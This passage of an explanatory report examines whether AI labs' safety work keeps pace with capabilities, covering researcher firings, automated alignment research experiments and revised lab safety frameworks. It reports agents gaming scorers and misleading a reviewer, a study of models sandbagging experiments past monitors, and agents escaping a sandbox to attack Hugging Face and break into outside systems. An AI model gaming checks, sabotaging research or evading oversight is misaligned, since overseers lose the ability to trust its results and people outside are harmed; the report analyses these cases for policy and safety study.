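Outside testers have even less authority because labs give them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies, and he blamed this dependence for short testing windows and limited access. An evaluator that criticizes a lab too strongly risks losing access to its next model.

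### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its rules on handling information, but gave no specifics.

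OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The three dispute this. Korbak said that OpenAI objected, only verbally, to the way Korbak had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Wang said that the stated reason was access to an executive's email.

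In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company had given Wang the email access for recruiting and that its IT staff failed to remove it on request. According to the letter, Wang told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Korbak had tried to follow policies that the company was still writing for an unprecedented investigation. All three deny leaking information about such monitoring to the press.

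Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without the evidence OpenAI says it has. Companies need rules on confidential information, and a lab that could not trust its staff with secrets would probably not let in outside evaluators. But rules that staff don't understand can reduce safety capacity. If employees are unsure what they may tell METR, they will probably tell it less, and the company will lose some of the benefit of letting METR in.

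The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict its work with METR. That had not obviously happened by October 22, when METR published the results of three weeks of testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. But the testing may have taken place before the firings, so it is limited evidence about how the relationship has changed since.

### Whether capacity is already growing

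The simplest objection to the fourth claim is that safety capacity is growing. METR has more money, more staff and better access than it had in November 2025. A large lab could expand its safety capacity faster, since it can move engineers from other projects and give them chips it already owns. But Benton argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. If Benton is right, labs have strong reasons to expand their safety teams much less than they need to, even though they could do more. A rule that applied to all of them would remove some of the competitive pressure.

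Better tools also let each person do more, as when the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had a model analyze the records. The gain for a whole job depends on how much of it the tools can speed up:

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that the tools help with and s is how many times faster they make it. If tools make 70% of an evaluator's work 10 times as fast, the evaluator becomes 2.7 times as productive. Even infinitely fast tools would raise this only to 3.3 times, because the other 30% takes as long as before. Some of the work that might remain calls for judgment, and models did poorly at that in METR's tests. They failed to design a useful evaluation and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. The limit would rise if AI systems learned to do that work too.

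A third objection is that safety teams do only part of a lab's safety work. A security alert, rather than an alignment test, led OpenAI to connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Anthropic staff who build practice tasks influence how its models behave, even if their job titles don't mention safety. A comparison of safety teams with capability teams would miss this work and make the shortage look worse than it is.

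These employees have other duties, though. An engineer responsible for launching a product may also have to check its filters, and both jobs become urgent in the same week. Spreading safety work across a company also creates more handovers in which a warning can get lost.

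## Whether AI can do the safety research

A lab that can't hire safety researchers fast enough may be able to use its own models to do safety research, an approach called automated alignment research. If this works, each new model adds to the supply of safety work as well as the demand for it, and it becomes much harder to argue that labs can't raise safety capacity in time. Anthropic tested the idea in two experiments, one published in April 2026 and a larger one in August.

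### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on a small-scale version of that problem, with a weak model in place of the human supervisor. A stronger model learns from training examples that the weak model has labeled, with many mistakes. The aim is for the stronger model to outperform the weak one.

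The researchers used two small open models, one about eight times the size of the other. In the main task, a model read two chatbot answers and predicted which one people preferred. The researchers scored each training method with this formula:

performance gap recovered = (result − weak model) / (strong ceiling − weak model)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. If the strong model reaches 65% after training on the teacher's labels, it scores (65 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.25. To score 0.97, it would have to reach 79.4%.

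Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, each in an isolated workspace with a vague suggestion about where to start. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, sent their predictions to a remote scorer and read each other's findings on a shared forum. After five days and 800 combined hours, their best method scored 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

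The comparison somewhat overstates Claude's advantage. Two people working eight-hour days would have put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning existing methods rather than inventing new ones. The agents could also use the scorer as often as they liked (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, technical report, 2026). Some of the 0.97 may therefore come from keeping methods that happened to suit that test.

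Results on other tasks are better evidence. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, which was still twice the human baseline. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse.

The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The method uses the strong model's judgments to estimate which of the weak teacher's labels are wrong and corrects them before training. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues give it a score of 0.78, well below the best. They suspect they applied the method poorly, since they tried only one simple way of drawing out the model's judgments.

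The agents also tried to game the score. On mathematics, one found that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to learn the correct answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries, but none of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When they patched the system, the agents found new ones.

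### Fixes for ten known failures

In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude a task closer to a safety team's usual work. They chose ten kinds of misbehavior that public tests can measure, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in data. For each kind, they picked a small open model that showed it.

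Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. Read the survey and the ranking of earlier attempts, search the web, and choose a method.
2. Write a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to a monitoring model, which rejects methods that use test data or copy a stronger model's answers.
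4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. Send it to a separate evaluator for scoring, and post the result for the other agents.

On each test, the evaluator measured how much each method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. It combined the results from three to five tests using a geometric mean, which penalizes unevenness. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. A method that made no progress on one test would score zero.

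According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw. The chosen methods did better in almost all the simulated conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool, and still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures at once in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

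Claude also outscored 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose a method. It beat the best human idea on all seven failures they worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average. But luck helped Claude, because its result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and the humans got one each. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals closed 20%, though Anthropic puts Claude's best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

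All ten fixes lowered the models' scores on following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods passed the study's check on general ability because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. A lab might refuse to release a model with such a drop, as Anthropic did with a safer version of Mythos 5 that employees found less usable.

In the most realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to improve a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. Its best solution used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for so little data. However, Petri was used both to guide the search and to grade the result, and Anthropic's full training has to prevent far more than ten kinds of failure.

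### How this could let safety keep pace

These results support an argument with five premises:

1. AI systems can do useful safety research at low cost.
2. The research they can do covers most of what a lab needs.
3. Someone can check the results as fast as the systems produce them.
4. The systems do the work honestly.
5. AI speeds up safety work enough to offset the faster growth in capabilities that it also causes.

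The experiments are good evidence for the first premise. An agent in the August study cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting training, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. The other premises are harder to defend.

### Questions without an automatic score

Both experiments gave Claude a number to improve. Four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) that the most important safety questions have no such number. They are most concerned about tasks that lack clear criteria for success and that people tend to judge wrongly. One is deciding whether good behavior in tests means that a new model is safe. A lab can't check its answer by releasing the model, because a mistake could be catastrophic.

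Another difficulty is combining evidence. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of exposing a model that secretly pursues its own goals. If the studies are independent, all ten will miss such a model about once in 1,000 times. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that would make them miss it, the overall chance of a miss rises to about 10%, even if each study was carried out without mistakes. Studies done by copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions.

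The August study includes a small example of a measure that was too narrow. A team of agents that saw only one test for hidden instructions closed 71% of the gap on it. On two similar tests, the same method closed 2% of the gap and made the model worse. Using several tests helped a great deal, but someone had to know which tests to include. The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fairly describes what the study tested.

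In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats alignment research as an especially important use of AI labor. In a talk on automating alignment the same year, Carlsmith suggested working in stages, starting with research that experiments or formal methods can check, then using the results to help automate the more conceptual work. The April experiment fits this plan. If weak supervisors can train strong models well, people might be able to train AI researchers to judge questions that have no automatic score.

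Bowkis and colleagues object that a lab couldn't tell whether the training had carried over to those questions without a way to judge the answers. Breaking a hard question into easier parts may help, but existing methods don't handle shared errors well.

Carlsmith's plan is still promising for much of the backlog. Anthropic's flawed practice tasks and unmonitored evaluations were mostly checkable problems, and more automated labor could have reduced both. Deciding whether the resulting model is safe enough to release is a different kind of work, which neither experiment tested.

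### Who checks the work

Checking the 1,601 methods that the August agents produced would take one person 40 working weeks at an hour each. In practice, people need to study only the few they plan to use, and they can eliminate most of the rest with withheld tests. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with those ideas themselves.

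That may change as the research gets harder. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch than human ones, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, so reviewers may not look for them. For example, an agent might give a file a name that lets the model being tested recognize the test. Reviewers are also under pressure to hurry when there is a lot of work to check.

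Labs can use AI to check AI, as in the August study. But Claude Opus 4.8 both invented the methods and monitored them, so it may have had the same blind spots in both roles.

Wen and colleagues expect the main limit to shift from having ideas to designing good evaluations. If so, people will have to do much of that design for now, since models did badly at it in METR's tests. Automation could therefore leave safety teams with more of the work that only people can do well, even as their share of the total work shrinks.

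### If the AI researcher is misaligned

An AI with its own goals could do poor safety research on purpose or hide a flaw in its successor. Anthropic's March 2025 paper *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* reported that models could deliberately spoil machine learning experiments without simple monitors detecting it. Another Anthropic study, from April 2026, found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Both of the company's automated research experiments relied mainly on teams of agents.

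Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. Frontier models are becoming harder to monitor in this way, so the same check may work less well on later models.

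A lab can still get useful work from a model it doesn't trust. It can keep test data where the agents cannot read it, as the August study did, so that an agent that sabotaged a fix would risk failing the test. It can also give the research to a weaker model that it understands better. These protections work best when the lab has a reliable test. On questions without one, a dishonest model could produce a convincing but wrong answer, and reviewers would have trouble telling it from an honest mistake.

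### The same tools speed up capability research

Capability research usually has better automatic metrics than safety research. For example, at each model release, Anthropic asks Claude to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

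Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability for this reason. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took about half an hour. But some serious failures may appear only when an agent works for several days. If each trial took three days, five agents would need about three months to test 150 ideas.

A lab decides what its AI researchers work on, so it can give them more computing power for safety than for capabilities, or let safety staff use a new model first. Capability research also has limits, since even a good idea may need a large, expensive training run. Automation makes it easier for safety research to keep pace, but it doesn't give a lab more reason to prioritize that research. A lab under competitive pressure may not do so, as OpenAI's broken promise to its Superalignment team suggests.

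### How much faster safety work would have to become

The earlier growth model, in which required work grows as capability to the power e, can include AI's contribution. Suppose that each person's output, with AI's help, grows as capability to the power a. If capability doubles every T months and headcount every S months, a team that starts with enough capacity keeps pace when:

a + T/S ≥ e

The optimistic case for automated research is that a is at least as large as e. The team then keeps pace however fast capability grows, because each improvement in the models enables enough extra safety work to meet the added need. If a is smaller than e, hiring has to make up the difference, and faster progress leaves less time to hire.

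The table shows how much each person's output would have to rise with every doubling of capability if headcount doubled each year. The 3.6-month column uses METR's estimate, and the 1.8-month column assumes that AI doubles the pace again.

| e | Capability doubles every 3.6 months | Capability doubles every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No rise needed | 11% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 27% |
| 1 | 62% | 80% |
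| 1.5 | 130% | 155% |

If e is 1, the 62% in the first column means each person's output must grow fivefold in a year and fivefold again the next. If AI made everyone four times as productive but brought no further improvement, a team that wasn't hiring would gain only about seven months.

The ratio of safety speed-up to capability speed-up that a lab needs depends on how well its safety team was already keeping pace. If AI doubles the pace of capability progress, a team that was just keeping pace needs its capacity to grow twice as fast as before, a ratio of one to one. A team whose capacity was growing at half the required rate needs it to grow four times as fast as before, a ratio of two to one.

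No lab appears to have published the figures needed to calculate this ratio. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams to compare their output with Mythos Preview to what it would be without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It did not report separate results for safety and capability researchers. Self-estimates are also a poor guide to overall progress, as the staff polls in METR's November review showed.

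The little evidence on safety research alone is less encouraging. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a safety researcher estimates that better tools could have made work on toy models three to five times as fast. After the project moved to real models, experiments took longer and success became harder to measure. The researcher expected that another 6 to 12 months of better tools would make the work only 1.5 to 2 times as fast as it had been a year earlier. This is one person's guess about one project, but that speedup is far below the fivefold yearly growth a team would need if e were 1.

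## How labs have changed their safety priorities

A safety framework is the closest thing a lab has to a written triage rule. In it, the lab lists the dangers its staff must test for first, the level of capability that requires action, and the action it must then take. Since early 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all revised their frameworks while continuing to build stronger models. Some revisions postpone work on a risk but keep a way to resume it, while others remove the obligation to do the work. Removing an obligation shrinks the safety backlog without anyone doing the work, because the backlog includes only what a lab's own standards require.

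### How OpenAI sorts risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, sets five tests for the dangers that get the most attention. The company tracks a capability closely only if:

- someone can describe a plausible route from the capability to the harm;
- OpenAI can measure the capability;
- the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
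- people could not already cause it with the tools of about 2021;
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

The three areas that passed were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High generally needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so it promised to halt further development of any model that reached that threshold until it had.

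Under the second test, a severe danger can still rank low because nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI had tracked nuclear and radiological weapons, but in 2025 it moved them to a list of "research categories", which it studies without applying all the requirements for tracked dangers. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The same list includes acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately doing badly on tests, and undermining safeguards. Two of those became much more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's framework had made some provision for them by calling for a report on safeguards against misalignment once a model reached a High threshold in a tracked area.

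Neither list included persuasion. OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The company said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through its usage rules, which ban political campaigning, and through investigations of influence operations. The definition does exclude most harm of this kind, because voter manipulation rarely causes deaths and its damage is gradual. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework, which covers harmful manipulation, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Regulation led the company to cover, at least on paper, a risk that its own definition had excluded.

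OpenAI also dropped the labels "low" and "medium", which it said had no practical role in its work. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk. Under the new version, it can release a model with High capability if the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Experts disagreed about the revision, with some praising its clearer categories and its attention to new threats such as models that copy themselves.

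### What a lab may do if a rival takes more risk

The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area and weaker protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

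These are real restrictions, and the last one is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it still ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the least careful company at the frontier. If every lab had the same clause, each could justify a standard slightly above the lowest one, and all of them could end up far below where they started. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because once one dangerous model is public, a second adds less danger, and each company can argue that its own contribution is small.

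Anthropic had a similar clause in the footnotes of its older policies. Williams and Freund trace the clause's history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI policy think tank. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version required only that a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

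### Google DeepMind's added thresholds

Google DeepMind's framework uses critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. In its September 2025 revision, Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment, much as OpenAI had, but its list of dangers stayed broader than OpenAI's. According to METR's comparison, the revised framework covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped five months earlier, as well as nuclear and radiological weapons and misalignment. It also contains conditions for halting both deployment and development.

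In April 2026, version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. The company says that, as part of ordinary development, it applies protections before a model reaches a critical level. More levels could give its staff earlier notice, but they also add thresholds to test for.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It paired levels of capability with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic said it would pause development and release if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level.

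Anthropic had already adjusted its rules to what its staff could manage. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after completing one round three days late. It had found that the shorter interval made teams favor frequent tests over thorough ones. The change was reasonable because the tests still had a deadline. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard. It argued that the biological risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the model's safeguards, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. The argument may be right, but Anthropic made the standard easier to meet in the same month it began applying it.

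Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the general promise to pause and divided the old commitments into the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Danger | What Anthropic promises on its own | What it recommends for every frontier lab |
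|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| New chemical or biological weapons | The same protections over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security against states |
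| Sabotage by a model | A description of the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Ambitious security projects, central logs of AI development, alignment assessments and outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed thieves, company insiders and the models themselves |

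Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage, but does not promise to meet the one on automated research. That recommendation is extremely demanding and would require controls that even a lab's chief executive could not get around.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, in which case Anthropic must match their protections before continuing. It does not promise to delay when close competitors have weak or unknown protections. In April the company clarified that it might pause in other cases too, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, states that it "would strongly consider pausing". METR's December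 2025 count of labs with halting conditions used Anthropic's older policy, so it now overstates how firm those conditions are.

Williams and Freund note that version 3 of Anthropic's policy no longer includes radiological and nuclear weapons or mentions cyber operations, and that Anthropic didn't explain why. Cyber had never been a full category in the policy, and the company kept testing for it. But five months later Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into outside systems during such tests, so it seems to have underestimated the cyber risk when it dropped the topic from the policy.

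### What risk reports replaced

Under the old policy, a model crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4 if it could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic then had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the most immediate risks from misaligned models. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3 of the policy.

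Risk reports took over much of this role. Anthropic now publishes one every three to six months. It describes the level of risk, whatever it is, rather than having to argue that the risk is below a fixed line, as it did before. The reports also cover internal models that pose significant additional risks. If the company finds that the industry as a whole poses a high risk and relies on competitors' behavior to justify continuing, it has to explain the comparison. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must then approve the report.

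The new policy makes Anthropic considerably more open. Anthropic had already written a sabotage report for Opus 4.6 that its policy did not strictly require, so it did not change the policy just to avoid paperwork. But a company that finishes a report showing high risk has now met its obligation, whereas the old policy would have required it to reduce the risk or stop.

The remaining threshold for automated research has also been hard to define, and Anthropic reworded it in April and again on July 8. The July wording excludes cases in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it, so overall progress stays steady. This exclusion fits Anthropic's stated aim of detecting the start of runaway acceleration. It also made the threshold harder to cross, one week before the date used in the August risk report to assess the company's models against it. METR later found it plausible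 that the models had crossed the threshold by that date.

Version 3 also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals, on which Anthropic grades itself. By April 2, less than six weeks after the policy took effect, the company had met two of the goals by launching several ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. A goal to launch projects is easy to meet, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

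### Astra and models kept inside

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached its framework's Critical threshold for cyber capabilities, and that it was pausing some work and slowing the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). It also paused certain frontier training (Kanchwala, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it later that month with stronger safeguards.

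The episode is evidence for firm thresholds. OpenAI had written down in advance what it would do at this level, and it did slow down. But it had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level, and it was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, when it already suspected that Astra had reached that level.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If that means 20% on top of the computing used for the monitored work, a fixed supply of chips would do about 17% less of that work. A lab that accepts this overhead is giving up research or sales for safety.

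According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists. The denial casts doubt on the OECD database entry that lists the team as disbanded.

Labs also withhold some models from the public altogether, including Anthropic's Model 2 and several of the OpenAI research models behind the Hugging Face attack. A lab can also release a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to users it trusts. OpenAI lists this as a possible safeguard, and Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters. Both approaches protect the public from misuse, but they do little about a model that misbehaves while the lab's own staff are using it.

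### Weaker protection inside the labs

GovAI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning argue that labs often run their most powerful models with important safeguards off. Chan said at a September 2026 briefing that models inside the labs had not necessarily gone through much safety testing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought that missing cyber safeguards and too little adversarial testing might have contributed to some of the summer's incidents, though he did not name one. Based on those incidents, he also suspected that the tests labs publish may not represent how they use their models.

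Both companies have confirmed part of this. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said that when its models broke into outside systems, they were running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company reduced the safeguards to test the full extent of the cyber risk. Turning off filters and refusals makes sense for that purpose, because testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. But the test is a poor reason to go without monitoring, since a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm doesn't stop a model from showing what it can do.

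The frameworks themselves prioritize protecting the public in some areas. For biological weapons, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, points out that no other category triggers these misalignment safeguards. OpenAI had nevertheless warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

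A lab has commercial reasons to protect its products first, since customers, reporters and regulators notice product failures immediately. Safeguards on internal work mostly slow the lab's own researchers. Protecting products first made sense when the main worry was a malicious user, but it makes less sense for misaligned agents, which may have more access inside a lab than any customer would give them.

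OpenAI has since changed its approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes protections for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defenses against misuse and misalignment after release.

Priorities can also shift within a research team, where a framework has less influence. In the December 2026 priorities update from Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a strong reason to study models internally, because good behavior in one setting may not show what training changed more generally. Anthropic has to report missed roadmap goals, but if a research project was never on the roadmap, a team could drop it without public notice.

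### Which changes count as triage

A lab practicing triage should be able to name the risk it is setting aside and give a date or condition for returning to it. Google DeepMind set no risk aside when it added levels, so this standard doesn't apply to that change. The other changes vary in how well they meet the standard.

| Change | Reason the lab gave | Date or condition for returning | Is it triage? |
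|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI studies nuclear and radiological risks instead of tracking them | Proper study requires classified information | Periodic review, with no date | Mostly |
| OpenAI drops persuasion | It does not fit the definition of severe harm | None | No |
| Anthropic drops nuclear, radiological and cyber risks | None | None | No |
| Anthropic stops promising security against states | One lab cannot reasonably do this alone | A clear lead, or competitors that have contained the risk | Partly |
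| OpenAI slows Astra | It could not rule out Critical capability | Safeguards that meet the Critical standard | No, because it delayed the exposure |
| OpenAI runs cyber tests with reduced safeguards | It wanted to measure full capability | None before the incidents | No |

The change to Anthropic's security promise is the hardest to judge. Anthropic openly acknowledges the risk, and each risk report must discuss whether its models have crossed the relevant thresholds and whether its protections meet the industry standard, much as a medic reassesses casualties. But both conditions for returning to the security work depend on Anthropic's competitors, so if the race stays close and some of them remain careless, the company may never have to do it.

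OpenAI's treatment of nuclear risk fits the definition of triage better. The company explains why it cannot do the testing alone and has committed to further research with government help. A date for the next review would remove most of the remaining doubt. OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is not triage, because the company did not claim to lack capacity. It decided, perhaps correctly, that the problem should be handled elsewhere.

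### Whether the labs are lowering their standards

Critics see a pattern in the timing of these revisions. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it had to comply, and dropped a research threshold two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out that its models had reached it. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework after its models began to score higher on it. Companies usually discover that a rule is flawed when they try to follow it, so no single case proves bad faith. But together the cases suggest that outsiders should not rely on a promise that a lab has not yet had to keep.

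Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, offers the most detailed defense in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He argues that rigid promises made in ignorance did harm. The old commitment to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, worked well because it made many departments cooperate on a difficult but achievable goal. The security commitment had mixed results. It drew effort toward a few measures for protecting model weights, and perhaps away from many ordinary improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

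The next levels posed a bigger problem. Company leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach them within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required protections in that time without something like a pause, possibly for years. Staff therefore knew that declaring that a model had reached one of these levels could badly damage the company. Karnofsky does not believe they made unreasonable decisions, but he describes enormous pressure to find that the models had not reached them. A strict rule can make a lab less honest about its own tests, and this is the best argument for replacing a pass-or-fail threshold with a report.

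Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone else to stop. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A lab that paused during such a period might seem to be raising a false alarm, and some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity.

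Astra complicates this defense. Karnofsky did not expect any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Six months later OpenAI did slow down, and it cited its threshold as one reason. The delay was short and followed an embarrassing breach, so it is weak evidence that a lab would accept a pause lasting years. Still, a firm rule with a specific consequence may have achieved something that a published description of the risk would not have.

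Williams and Freund first disliked Anthropic's revision, then came to favor it on balance. They think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would probably have broken or escaped through its own exception. But they worry that other labs will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its roadmap. It could keep such a promise whatever its competitors did.

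The remaining disagreement is over whether one lab's pause would reduce the total risk. Suppose that four labs each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 7.8%

If one lab stops and the others carry on as before, the total risk falls to about 5.9%. It returns to 7.8% only if the risk from each of the other three rises by about a third, to roughly 2.7%. These numbers are invented to illustrate what someone arguing against a unilateral pause has to assume. Competitors might become more dangerous if they gained the paused lab's customers, or if the field lost that lab's safety research and influence on policy. These effects would have to be quite large to cancel out the benefit of a pause, and Anthropic describes them but doesn't estimate their size.

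## Slowing development instead

A safety team that can't grow fast enough could still keep pace if models improved more slowly. In the earlier growth model, when e is 1, a team that doubles its capacity every year keeps up only if capability takes at least a year to double. METR estimates that time horizons double every 3.6 months, so progress would have to slow to less than a third of its current rate. If e is 0.5, a doubling time of six months would be enough.

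In autumn 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI argued for limits on the pace of AI development, and both companies held back some of their training.

### What pacing means

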